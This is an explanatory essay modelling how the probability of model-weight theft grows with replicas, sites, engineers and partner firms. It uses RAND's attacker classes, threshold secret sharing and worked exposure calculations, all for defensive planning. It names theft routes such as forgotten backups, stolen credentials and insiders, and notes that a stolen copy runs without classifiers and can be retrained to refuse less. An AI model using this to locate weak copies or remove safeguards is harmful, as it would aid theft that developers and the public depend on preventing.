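# How the risk of model-weight theft grows with copies, sites and staff

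## Model weights and the fleets that serve them

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts to make the model work. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, can have hundreds of billions of them or more. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Model-weight theft means copying them without the developer's permission.

A developer that sells access to a model to millions of people has to load copies of its weights onto many machines in many buildings, some of which belong to other firms, and give engineers the permissions they need to keep those machines running. A thief needs only one complete copy, so the risk of theft tends to grow with the service. How steeply it grows depends mostly on whether the copies' defenses fail independently or together, and on what a person who reaches one copy can read.

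### What the thief gains

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, gives an economic reason for guarding the weights above everything else. They are the product of all the data, computing power and research that went into training, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense but still needs the model's architecture (the plan of how the weights fit together) and computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words, so the sum reported for training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. RAND considered the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and thought a thief might infer it from the weights' structure anyway.

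Ordinary customers never have access to the weights. They send text to the developer's servers and get text back, and the developer can log the exchange, block it or close the account. These controls stop working once someone runs a copy of the weights on other hardware. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, have identical weights, as rud.is (2026) noted in a reading of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Fable 5, the general release, runs behind a broader set of blocking classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for dangerous content, while Mythos 5 is available by invitation only. Someone who copied the weights from a machine serving Fable 5 would also have Mythos 5, without the classifiers.

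Some of a model's caution is stored in its weights, because developers train models to refuse certain requests, but further training can reduce it. Claude Gov, a version that Anthropic trained for national-security customers, refuses less than the standard model, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). A thief with enough computing power could also try to train a stolen model to refuse less.

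The developer also cannot take a stolen copy back. The copy keeps working even if the developer changes every password and shuts down the machine it leaked from. RAND knew of at least one case by 2024, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It also observed that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the developer has published it. The same is true after a public leak, because outsiders then have the same weights that the best-defended data centre in the fleet is protecting. Anthropic's policy proposal *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) counts the unauthorised exfiltration of weights as a "critical safety incident".

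Weights are in one respect easier to guard than a company's other secrets, because nobody can memorise them, so a thief has to move a large file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later companion study, points out that research ideas are scattered across source code, documents and people's heads, and that a short conversation can give some of them away.

### How large the file is

The size follows from a simple rule:

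size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model's size in bytes is its number of parameters (the individual learned numbers) times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. A model with 1 trillion parameters at 16 bits each takes 1 trillion × 16 ÷ 8 = 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB). At 8 bits per parameter, the same model takes 1 TB. Engineers call this compression quantization and use it to make models cheaper to run.

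RAND assumed that frontier models, the most capable of their time, take up terabytes and would keep growing. It considered this an advantage for defenders, since large transfers are easier to notice and stop. The advantage is limited, however, because 2 TB fits on a single ordinary disk.

### From partners down to replicas

An inference fleet is the set of machines that run a trained model to answer users. The organisations involved are the developer and its partners, the outside firms that hold or run the weights. A partner may be a cloud provider or a customer that runs the model on its own premises. A cloud provider groups nearby data centres, or sites, into regions. Each site contains servers, called nodes, which usually have several accelerator chips to do the arithmetic. A replica is one running instance of the model, with one full set of weights in memory.

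A large model often needs several nodes for one replica. Suppose a node has eight chips with 192 gigabytes (GB) of memory each, or 1,536 GB in total, which is too little for the 2 TB model. Two such nodes have 3,072 GB, enough for the weights and a little over 1,000 GB of working data from conversations in progress. Each node then holds about half of the weights, so a person who copied one node's memory would have half a model, which does not run. This protection is limited because each node has to load its half from somewhere, and a complete set of files may be stored nearby.

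### Why companies add copies

Peak demand sets the minimum number of replicas. If one replica of this model can produce 5,000 tokens a second across all its users, and demand peaks at 1.5 million tokens a second (both figures are invented), the company needs 300 replicas on 600 nodes. Those nodes hold 300 copies of the same 2 TB of weights in memory, or 600 TB in total.

Peaks in demand also push traffic across borders. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs AI models from several developers through a service called Bedrock. *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) announced that AWS could send a customer's request for that model to any supported commercial region worldwide with room for it. AWS said this was to handle unplanned bursts of traffic that one region could not absorb. A region can answer only if the weights are there, so this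 routing requires copies in every supported region.

Outages add spare copies on top. If the company wants to survive the loss of any one region at peak load, the remaining regions must be able to carry all 300 replicas' worth of work:

| Regions | Replicas in each | Replicas in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 600 |
| 3 | 150 | 450 |
| 4 | 100 | 400 |
| 6 | 60 | 360 |

In general the total is 300 × k ÷ (k − 1) for k regions. Spare capacity costs less when the fleet is spread over more regions, because less hardware stands idle, so a company that looks only at its hardware bill will drift towards more regions. Going from two regions to six also triples the number of places where the weights are stored.

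Distance is another reason to run copies at several sites. Light in optical fibre travels roughly 200,000 kilometres a second, so a question and its answer spend at least a tenth of a second in transit when the user is 10,000 kilometres from the machine. That delay hardly matters for one long answer, but it does matter in a spoken conversation or for a program that calls the model hundreds of times in a row.

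The law also requires some customers to keep their data inside a country or bloc, so they cannot use a replica on another continent even if it is idle. AWS's *Regional availability by models* recommends routing within one geography for customers under data-residency rules such as the European Union's data protection regulation, and within a single region for the strictest cases. The company cannot pool this capacity with the rest of the fleet, which makes it more expensive. Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)* lists a 10 per cent surcharge for regional routing and attributes it to the cost of dedicated regional capacity.

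### Where one developer's models run

Anthropic's documents give outsiders a partial picture of such a fleet. The February 2026 *Risk Report* lists four platforms for the company's less widely used general-purpose models: Anthropic's own service, Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure. Claude Gov runs in two further environments, the AWS clouds for Secret and Top Secret work. Its users need at least a Secret clearance and must work from accredited networks, and Anthropic said that it did not monitor their usage. Customers also run fine-tuned models, which they or Anthropic have trained further for a particular purpose, on Bedrock and Anthropic's own service.

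The Bedrock page also lists the geographic routes for each model. Claude Opus 4.6 has a global route and separate routes for the United States, the European Union, Japan and the Asia-Pacific area. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has all of these except Asia-Pacific, and Claude Haiku 4.5 has the global, US and EU routes. The more recent Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 have only the global and US routes. This does not confine their weights to the United States, because Anthropic describes the global route as sending each request to whichever region has capacity. Mythos 5.2 is on the global route even though Anthropic restricts who may use it. Restricting customers does not necessarily keep the number of copies small. Mythos 5 has the same weights as the widely sold Fable 5, so every machine that serves Fable 5 holds them.

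The Bedrock page has no figures for sites, nodes or replicas. AWS lists the regions where customers can call each model, but this does not show how many regions hold the weights, because a call made in one region can be processed in another. Developers also have a security reason not to publish such details. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with dates, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. Anyone who models the risk from outside therefore has to assume a number of copies and test how much the result depends on it.

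### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

The other half of the problem is the strength of the thief, which developers and policy analysts now describe in terms taken from the 2024 RAND report. The report draws on interviews with about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the resources and skills behind an operation. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each as the protection needed against the class with the same number. Each level has a benchmark, which is a list of the minimum measures a system at that level should have. The right-hand column of the table lists measures from these benchmarks that concern copies of the weights and access to them.

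| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: hobbyists and untargeted mass attacks | Best-effort encryption of weights, access logs |
| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, monitoring of copies across the company network |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Central storage, interfaces that hinder copying, two independent security layers |
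| SL4 | OC4: standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups | Output-rate limits in hardware, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | OC5: the few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

An output-rate limit caps how much data can leave the place where the weights are stored. Confidential computing uses hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory and releases the keys only to approved code. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, and that implementing all its measures would probably require help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out a first revision of requirements for data centres.

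Under these classes, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. They range from unpatched software and stolen credentials to bribery, break-ins and compromised suppliers. Several categories give attackers more opportunities as the fleet grows, because each new site is another place to break into and each new partner adds suppliers to compromise and people to bribe. One vector is the existence of additional, less secure copies. RAND warned that the weights can be stolen through such a copy even if security is otherwise comprehensive.

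For each vector, the experts estimated feasibility on a scale from 1 to 5. Each score represents the chance that a single operation by the most capable attacker in a class succeeds at that step against an average technology company with SL1 protection. RAND added that the overall chance is higher when many attackers try. The scores help describe the attacker, but they don't account for the number of copies, sites or staff, so they cannot by themselves show how risk grows with a fleet. The experts also agreed much more about the weaker attackers than about OC4 and OC5, which include the most capable states and many operations that never become public.

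RAND considered five environments in which weights need protection: training, research, the developer's internal use, a public API (the interface through which customers' programs call the model) and on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model independently. A service such as Bedrock doesn't fit neatly into one category, because customers use it through an API but Anthropic says its partner operates the platform.

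From SL2 upwards, RAND treats gathering all copies into a limited number of monitored systems as critical, and SL3 adds a sharp cut in the number of people with access. The business reasons for adding copies described above all conflict with the first requirement. RAND acknowledged this conflict. It assumed that customers need the model online at high availability, and its SL5 storage rule makes an exception for production use, which covers inference fleets.

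### Where Anthropic placed its own security in 2026

Anthropic calls its current protections against misuse and theft ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help to create novel chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans protection at least as strong as ASL-3 and recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". It stated that it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. Anthropic introduced this split when it rewrote the policy in February. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, found that the rewrite recast SL4 as an industry-wide recommendation and lowered none of the company's existing protections.

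In its roadmap, with goals as of 5 May 2026, Anthropic said it aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but declined to promise any particular effectiveness against future attackers. In August, *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, criticised the company for still taking only ASL-3 precautions and for treating nation-state attackers as out of scope. If that reading is right, the declared target is below SL4, which by definition must stop most standard operations of state-sponsored groups. The redactions make it harder to judge from outside whether the protections amount to a full SL3.

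There is less evidence about other companies. In its later study, RAND guessed that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures for the lower security levels, but this leaves open whether they implement those for SL3 and above.

After early discussions, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks, the most radical remedy and the core of RAND's SL5 storage rule, would be feasible within the next one to two years. It also postponed the first phase of its long-range security research from 15 May to 30 September 2026 to free resources for general hardening of its systems, which it wants largely finished by July 2027.

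## What counts as a copy and what counts as exposure

A developer can't work out how likely its model is to be stolen just by counting the replicas it runs, because some copies are useless to a thief and some people who hold no copy could make one in minutes.

Exposure is the probability, over a stated period, that someone steals at least one complete, usable copy of the weights. The period matters because a 1 per cent chance each year comes to nearly 5 per cent over five years. The threshold is one copy because the first theft causes most of the harm, since the thief can easily duplicate the file. This is a simplification, because if a government steals the weights and keeps them to itself, a later theft by a criminal gang does new harm that isn't counted.

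The definition also leaves out imitation. RAND lists two ways to approximate a model by querying it: distillation, which trains a new model on the answers, and extraction, which infers the weights from them. Researchers with ordinary customer access have recovered the embedding matrices (the tables that turn tokens into numbers) of several OpenAI models. RAND's experts gave opinions on extraction ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible. Both methods work from the model's answers, so the number of copies producing them makes no difference.

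### Attack surface and expected loss

The attack surface is the set of places, interfaces and people through which an attacker could reach the weights. It can grow while exposure falls. Suppose a company replaces one neglected test cluster, which has a 2 per cent chance of theft each year, with four well-run clusters at 0.1 per cent each. It now has more places to defend, but its exposure has dropped to about 0.4 per cent a year.

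Some security specialists would object to this distinction. RAND quotes the researcher Mark Dowd as saying that "the attack surface is the vulnerability" once an attacker is persistent, and that the particular bug hardly matters. An attacker with years to spend may keep looking until they breach one of the four clusters, and the figure of 0.1 per cent would then be far too low. This is a good reason to estimate exposure separately for each class of attacker. The two concepts are still distinct, because a company has to decide which parts of its attack surface to fix first.

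Expected loss is exposure multiplied by the harm a theft would do. If theft of a new model would cost $2 billion and its exposure is 0.5 per cent a year, the expected loss is $10 million a year. If an old model has ten times the exposure but its theft would cost $20 million, the expected loss is $1 million a year. A company that counts only its own losses will underestimate the harm if the model could also help someone hurt the public.

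### Extra copies help availability and hurt secrecy

Keeping a file on two servers instead of one makes it less likely to become unavailable but more likely to be stolen, because a thief needs to read only one copy. If each server has a 1 per cent chance of being down on a given day, and they fail independently, the chance that both are down is 1 in 10,000. If each also has an independent 1 per cent chance, over a year, that a thief reads its file, the chance that the thief reads at least one copy is just under 2 per cent.

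Cryptographers faced this problem with keys before it arose for model weights. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, pointed out that a key is most secure in one well-guarded place, but a single computer breakdown or the keyholder's sudden death can then make it unavailable. Keeping copies elsewhere solves that problem but increases the danger of a breach. He proposed a threshold scheme that divides a secret into n pieces, so that any k of them are enough to rebuild it but k − 1 reveal nothing about it.

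The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The owner picks a random slope, say 4, and works modulo 11, so that numbers wrap round to 0 after 10. The line 7 + 4x then has the value 0 at x = 1, 4 at x = 2 and 8 at x = 3, and each person receives one of these values. Any two people can reconstruct the line and read off the secret at x = 0. One person alone can't narrow it down, because exactly one line passes through their point for each possible secret from 0 to 10, so all eleven remain equally likely. If recovery should take k pieces, the owner replaces the line with a polynomial of degree k − 1, which k points determine. With three pieces needed out of five, the owner can lose two and still recover the secret, and a thief who steals two learns nothing about it.

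Herlihy and Tygar (1987), in *How to Make Replicated Data Secure*, applied the threshold idea to files and databases stored at many sites. They noted that distribution can improve speed and fault tolerance but makes security harder, because keeping every store physically secure is difficult, particularly when there are many. Under their protocols, an adversary who sees fewer than a threshold number of stores cannot work out the data. They described the protocols as having low overhead, with only slightly more message traffic. Naor and Wool (1998), in *Access Control and Signatures via Quorum Secret Sharing*, objected that the scheme controlled access to the whole database at once and had no way to revoke a user's access. Weights have the same revocation problem, since anyone who has assembled them once can keep them.

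An inference fleet is more like a set of programs that answer requests than a set of stored files. Reiter and Birman studied such programs in *How to Securely Replicate* (1994), and they too warned that many servers are often harder to protect from an intruder than one. Their method works if there are more than t + b servers, where t is the largest number that may be faulty and b is how many of those an intruder may control. With five servers, an intruder can take over two and customers will still accept only correct answers, because a valid answer needs a signature that at least three servers produce together, each with its own piece of the signing key.

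Reiter and Birman's method protects the correctness of the answers and the availability of the service, but it does not keep the servers' data secret. Each server computes every answer itself, so it needs the data in usable form. An intruder on one server can therefore read whatever data that server uses, although they cannot forge an answer. Reiter and Birman acknowledged that their method did not immediately extend to a service that also needed secrecy, and cited Herlihy and Tygar's work as the approach for data that must stay secret.

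*Separating agreement from execution for Byzantine fault tolerant services* deals with systems that keep working when some of their machines behave maliciously. It says that in earlier designs "exploiting the weakest replica can be sufficient to compromise the system". It proposes a "privacy firewall", a layer of machines that filters what the replicas can send out, so a compromised replica can still read the secret but cannot easily send it out. Output-rate limits serve a similar purpose for model weights.

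### Why weights are hard to split

A replica of a language model is in the same position as Reiter and Birman's servers. To produce a token, its chips multiply numbers by the weights, so the weights have to be in memory in a form the chips can use. Confidential computing can hide that memory from whoever runs the machine, but the chips still need the unencrypted weights. A developer could store the weights as threshold pieces, but every replica would have to reassemble them when it started and keep the complete weights in memory while it ran.

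Shamir described a machine for signing company cheques that rebuilds the signing key from three executives' cards and then destroys it. Between signatures the machine holds no secret, so it needs no protection against inspection. A busy model replica uses its weights continuously, so it cannot discard them between tokens.

Threshold schemes suit data that people seldom read. In *Verifiable Secret Redistribution for Archive Systems*, Wong, Wang and Wing designed one for material such as medical records and classified documents, and accepted slower retrieval in return for better protection. When servers join or leave, their scheme avoids rebuilding the data on a central machine even temporarily, because an intruder there would see every secret. In an inference fleet, every replica has to rebuild the weights to run the model.

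Storage is a smaller obstacle. Naor and Wool explain that the pieces of a secret cannot be expected to be shorter than the secret, so a three-of-five scheme for 2 TB of weights would take up 10 TB, and each replica would have to fetch 6 TB to load them, which is wasteful but possible.

In principle, machines can also compute with their pieces of a secret without ever assembling it. In Reiter and Birman's signature scheme, each server applies its piece of the key, and the results combine into one valid signature. Cryptographers have extended the idea to arbitrary calculations. To run a language model this way, however, the machines would have to exchange messages at many steps in every layer for every token, which would probably make a commercial service far too slow.

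### Testing the definition

A copy is readable if someone who controls its location can read it without breaking encryption. An encrypted weights file whose key is stored elsewhere is therefore not a readable copy. Naor and Wool even proposed that servers holding encrypted data need no physical protection, because a separate group of servers controls decryption. Exposure then depends mostly on the key, which is typically only 32 bytes long and so is easier to smuggle out than the weights. But because the key is so small and is needed only when a replica loads the file, a threshold scheme works well for it.

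If one key opens fifty encrypted files, a leak of that key can expose all fifty. RAND gives the example of DVD encryption, which became permanently useless after its decryption key leaked by accident. The encrypted files need guarding too, because a thief who has copied one can wait for the key to leak. Re-encrypting the developer's own files under a new key does not protect the stolen copy, which the old key still opens. If an intruder at the storage site can make the system decrypt a file, that file counts as readable.

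A replica may span eight machines, each holding an eighth of the model. RAND leaves open whether a portion of the weights would be useful to an attacker. But an eighth of the model differs from a threshold piece, because it consists of real weights and stays valid as long as the model is in use. The owner of a threshold scheme can issue new pieces of the same secret that don't combine with the old ones. Shamir recommended doing this often, and Wong and colleagues used a similar idea to stop intruders who take over servers one after another.

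The eighths are also interchangeable between replicas. In a fleet of 300 replicas on 2,400 machines, the first eighth from one replica works with the second eighth from any other. A thief breaking into machines at random would need about 22 on average to collect all eight parts (8 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8) ≈ 21.7), while one who knew what each machine held would need only eight. The split therefore makes theft harder if a thief must break into each machine separately, but helps very little if one stolen password opens them all.

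Splitting a model across machines can limit an intruder on one machine to part of the weights, but shared storage can remove this protection. Suppose 1,000 replicas, each split across eight machines, load their weights from one shared file. There is one copy on disk and 1,000 in memory. If every machine has permission to read the whole file, an intruder on any one of the 8,000 machines can obtain a complete copy. Counting only the files on disk would miss nearly all of the ways to reach the weights. The developer can restore the protection by letting each machine read only its own part of the file.

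An engineer who holds no copy of the weights can still create a readable one if she is allowed to start replicas on a machine she controls, so an inventory has to include that permission. If she can start replicas only on machines she cannot log in to, the permission does not give her a readable copy. RAND notes that most uses of the weights do not require flexible access to the full file, so a company can often withhold that access. A threshold also works for permissions, since a dishonest engineer needs two accomplices if three people must approve each new copy.

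A backup is a copy kept only for availability. Even an encrypted backup is readable if its key is stored beside it. Weights need few backups, because a released version does not change and every running replica already holds a full set. One or two encrypted files, with the key divided among several people, would be enough to recover from a mistake that wiped every replica.

Training software regularly saves snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. An early checkpoint may be worth little, but a late one can be nearly as capable as the finished product, and it may refuse fewer requests if the developer saved it before training the model to refuse them. The definition must therefore count a copy as "usable" if it is useful to a thief, even if it differs from the version on sale.

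### Copies that nobody tracks

Backups and checkpoints are easy to forget. RAND's list of attack vectors includes additional, less secure copies of the weights. Some are deliberate, such as backups or a research team's local copies, but the security team does not know about them or has not protected them properly. Others are accidental, such as files left over from training or a temporary copy that a researcher never deleted.

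Two of RAND's cases involve personal data. An employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs had records on 17.5 million veterans and active-duty military personnel, by RAND's figure, on a laptop that was later stolen. Uber kept backups of databases with user data in a non-production environment, one that did not serve customers. This environment was less secure, and attackers exploited it. Uber's case is the closer comparison to model weights, because researchers and engineers need weights outside the customer-facing servers to test and improve the model, whereas 2 TB of weights would not fit on many laptops.

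A few such copies can outweigh a large fleet. Suppose a company tracks 400 copies, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of theft in a year, and has forgotten three others, each with a 1 in 500 chance. These figures are invented. When chances are this small and independent, adding them gives a good approximation:

| Copies | Chance of theft for each | Contribution to exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 400 tracked | 0.001% | 0.4% |
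| 3 forgotten | 0.2% | 0.6% |

A company that left three forgotten copies off its list would estimate its exposure at 0.4 per cent when the true figure is about 1 per cent. Doubling the tracked fleet would raise exposure by less than deleting the forgotten copies would lower it. The list should therefore include an allowance, even a rough one, for copies that nobody tracks.

A developer can estimate how many copies of the weights exist, including those nobody knows about, by searching twice in different ways, much as ecologists estimate fish populations. Suppose a scan of the company's storage for very large files finds 40 copies, a review of its copying logs finds 30, and 24 copies appear in both. The scan found 24 of the 30 copies in the logs, or 80 per cent. If it also found 80 per cent of all copies, there are about 50 in total. The two searches together found 46, so about four are still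 missing.

This estimate will probably be too low, because a copy in an unusual place is likely to escape both searches. It also leaves out disks that have left the building and any partner systems that the developer cannot search. RAND recommends keeping all copies on a few monitored systems, which leaves fewer places to search. On a partner's systems, the developer has to rely on the partner to follow this recommendation.

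## The probability of theft when each copy is a separate risk

The simplest way to model a fleet is to treat every copy of the weights as a separate target. Let p be the chance that someone steals one particular copy within a year. The copy then escapes theft with probability 1 − p. If the copies' fates are independent, all n of them escape with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, and exposure is what remains:

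P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

This holds only if thefts of different copies are independent, p is the same everywhere, and one theft is enough to lose the model, as the definition of exposure assumes. Replicas in the same building share locks, administrators and software, so their thefts are probably not independent, and it often makes more sense to treat n as the number of sites. Using a single value of p is only a convenience.

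With p at 1 per cent, the formula gives the results below. This rate and the other theft rates in the worked examples are invented.

| Copies (n) | n × p | Exposure over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9.6% |
| 30 | 30% | 26% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% |
| 300 | 300% | 95% |

### Why the curve starts straight and then flattens

The product np is the average number of thefts a year. When np is small, it nearly equals the exposure, because years with two or more thefts are rare. A closer approximation is np − (np)²/2, which for ten copies gives 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 per cent; the exact figure is 9.6 per cent. With 100 copies there is one theft a year on average, but some years have two or three and 37 per cent of years have none.

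An extra copy changes whether a company loses the model in a given year only if thieves miss all the other copies. The second copy therefore adds 0.99 percentage points to the annual probability of at least one theft, the 101st adds 0.37 and the 301st adds 0.05. A company with so many copies that another adds little risk will almost certainly lose the model anyway. The average number of thefts also keeps rising in proportion to the number of copies, and later thefts can do new harm.

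A company that wants to keep its model secret has to stay on the straight part of the curve, where the risk of theft is roughly proportional to the number of copies. To hold that risk at 1 per cent a year with 300 copies, p, the annual chance that a given copy is stolen, has to be about 1 in 30,000. If the number of copies doubles to 600, p has to halve to about 1 in 60,000 to keep the risk the same.

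### One weak site

When the risks differ, the calculation multiplies each copy's own chance of escaping:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Suppose a company has 30 sites with a 0.1 per cent chance of theft each year and one site with a 5 per cent chance. All 30 good sites escape with probability 0.999^30, or 97.0 per cent, and the weak site escapes with probability 95 per cent. Multiplying the two gives 92.2 per cent, so exposure is 7.8 per cent. The weak site carries as much risk as 51 good ones. The table compares some ways of reducing the total:

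| Change | Exposure over a year |
|---|---|
| None | 7.8% |
| Close 10 of the good sites | 6.9% |
| Halve the risk at all 30 good sites | 6.4% |
| Bring the weak site up to the standard of the others | 3.1% |
| Close the weak site | 3.0% |

If an auditor inspected one typical site, found a risk of 0.1 per cent and applied it to all 31 sites, they would report a total risk of 3.1 per cent, less than half the true figure. To estimate the total, a company has to look for its riskiest sites, because a random sample of a few could easily miss the one that accounts for most of the risk.

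This result depends little on whether the thefts are independent. Even if they are related, exposure is at least the largest single risk and at most the sum of all the risks, which here means between 5 and 8 per cent. For 100 copies that each carry a 1 per cent risk, the limits are 1 and 100 per cent, so shared weaknesses could change that result greatly.

The number of copies therefore matters less than how weak the worst sites are, although a larger fleet is more likely to include a weak site. If every new site has a 2 per cent chance of being weak because of a configuration mistake, a fleet of 31 sites has a 47 per cent chance of containing at least one weak site, and a fleet of 62 has a 71 per cent chance. A company that can't hold every new site to the same standard should expect its exposure to grow faster than its number of good sites would suggest.

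The same arithmetic applies inside a single site. RAND observed that different kinds of attack can often act as independent paths to the weights, and that spending on defence against one kind does not make up for gaps in another. If a site's yearly risk is 0.07 per cent from hacking and 0.03 per cent from break-ins, eliminating break-ins still leaves a risk of 0.07 per cent. Adding layers of defence to the same path reduces the risk on that path, because a thief has to get through all of them. Two independent layers that each fail 3 per cent of the time let a thief through 0.09 per cent of the time, and a third such layer would cut that to 0.003 per cent.

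### Copy-years

A yearly probability is awkward for copies that exist for a week or for ten years. It is easier to use a rate, written λ (lambda), which is the expected number of thefts per copy per year. The quantity that λ multiplies is the number of copy-years, much as epidemiologists count person-years. One copy that exists for a year is one copy-year, and so are twelve copies that exist for a month each. With C copy-years in total:

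P = 1 − e^(−λC)

For small risks, λ and p are nearly equal. For example, a yearly probability of 1 per cent corresponds to a rate of 1.005 per cent. If rates differ between copies, λC becomes the sum of each copy's rate times the time it existed. A fleet that grows steadily from 100 replicas in January to 500 in December accumulates 300 copy-years, the same as a constant fleet of 300.

The risk from short-lived copies is easy to overstate. Suppose a fleet always has 300 replicas running, but each lasts only a week because of software updates and changes in demand. The company then creates 15,600 replicas a year. At a rate of 1 theft per 100,000 copy-years, the annual probability of theft is 0.3 per cent, the same as for 300 permanent replicas. An analyst who assigned a full year's risk to each of the 15,600 replicas would get 14 per cent.

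Some of the risk does not depend on time, because creating a copy means moving the weights and deleting one can go wrong. If one in a thousand of those 15,600 replicas leaves a complete file behind on a disk, about 16 stray files exist by the end of the year. Because they appear gradually, they add up to only about 8 copy-years in the first year. If each forgotten copy has a 1 in 500 chance of being stolen per year, the chance of theft from stray files in the first year is about 1.5 per cent, five times that from the running fleet. If nobody cleans up, stray files add another 23 copy-years in the second year, and the yearly chance rises to about 4.6 per cent.

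Replacing replicas every week helps against a slow thief only if the replacement also shuts the intruder out, for example by rebuilding the machine from clean software. Otherwise the thief can keep copying, because the next replica holds identical weights.

Retired models go on accumulating copy-years as long as anyone keeps their weights. Suppose a model runs on 300 replicas for two years at a rate of 1 in 100,000, and the company then keeps three archived copies, less carefully guarded, for ten more years at 1 in 500:

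| Period | Copy-years | Exposure | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years in service | 600 | 0.6% | $9 million |
| Ten years in the archive | 30 | 5.8% | $6 million |

The last column assumes that theft would cost $2 billion in the first year and half as much in each year after that. The archive accounts for most of the exposure but less than half of the expected loss, because the model is worth little to a thief by the time it is archived. If its value fell more slowly, the archive would account for most of both. Deleting the archived copies prevents further copy-years from accumulating, but the earlier ones still count because someone may already have stolen the model without anyone noticing.

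A company should keep these totals separately for each set of weights, since stealing an old model does not give a thief the new one. Products that share weights, as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 do, belong in the same total, and retiring one of them does not end the risk that those weights will be stolen.

### Staff, partners and double counting

People and partner firms add their own terms to the exponent. Let s be the yearly rate at which one person with operational access steals the weights or loses control of that access to a thief, and let r be the yearly rate at which a partner's central systems let a thief in. Then, for a year with n copies, m people and k partners:

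P = 1 − e^(−(λn + sm + rk))

If the chance of theft is 1 in 100,000 through each of 300 copies, 1 in 10,000 through each of 50 engineers and 1 in 1,000 through each of three partners, the three terms are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 per cent, and exposure is about 1.1 per cent.

The sum is correct only if each possible theft is counted once. Suppose all 50 engineers can reach all 300 copies, and the yearly risk that one of them steals the weights is 0.5 per cent. The number of copies doesn't change that risk, because a dishonest engineer who can already read one copy gains nothing from being able to read the other 299. An analyst who assigned the 0.5 per cent to each copy and treated the copies as independent would wrongly put the yearly risk from insiders at 78 per cent.

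To avoid this, a developer can ask whether removing one copy would have prevented the theft. If a thief gets in through an unpatched server, removing that server's copy would have helped, so the theft counts as a risk from the copy. If a thief tricks an engineer into giving up a password that opens every machine, removing one copy would not have helped, so the theft counts as a risk from the person. An attack on a cloud provider's central administration system counts as a risk from the partner for the same reason. The developer may leave out a partner's engineers because they are not on its payroll, or count them twice, once as people and once as part of the partner.

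When the risks are sorted this way, exposure no longer grows in proportion to the number of copies. If the company doubles its replicas from 300 to 600 without adding staff or partners, exposure rises from 1.1 to 1.4 per cent. If the larger fleet also needs 25 more engineers with the same access, exposure rises to about 1.6 per cent, and the engineers account for nearly half of the total increase.

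### Nobody has measured p

No public measurement of p exists for any inference fleet, so the rates in these examples are only illustrative. For 300 independent copies, a p of 1 in a million gives a yearly exposure of 0.03 per cent, while 1 in 1,000 gives 26 per cent. An outsider's error in estimating the number of replicas would usually change the result much less. As long as the risks are small, doubling the number of copies roughly doubles the copy term, whatever the exact value of p.

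The usual way to estimate a theft rate is to divide the number of thefts by the number of copy-years. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counted one or two irreversible leaks by 2024, but this need not be a contradiction, because the safety report mentions theft and leakage separately. Alper later wrote in a Reuters story, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that only a few cases of stolen weights had come to light.

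Even a record with no thefts would only put an upper limit on the rate. If the true rate is λ, the chance of seeing no theft in C copy-years is e^(−λC), which drops to 5 per cent when λC reaches 3. A clean record rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above 3 ÷ C. If all developers had together accumulated 10,000 copy-years without a theft, the rate could still be as high as 0.03 per cent per copy per year. At that rate, a developer with 1,000 copies would have a 26 per cent chance of at least one theft in a year.

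The ceiling is higher still if some thefts stay secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concluded that estimates based only on detected operations would be systematically too low. If one theft in five became known, the ceiling in the example would be five times as high and the exposure of the 1,000-copy fleet could reach 78 per cent.

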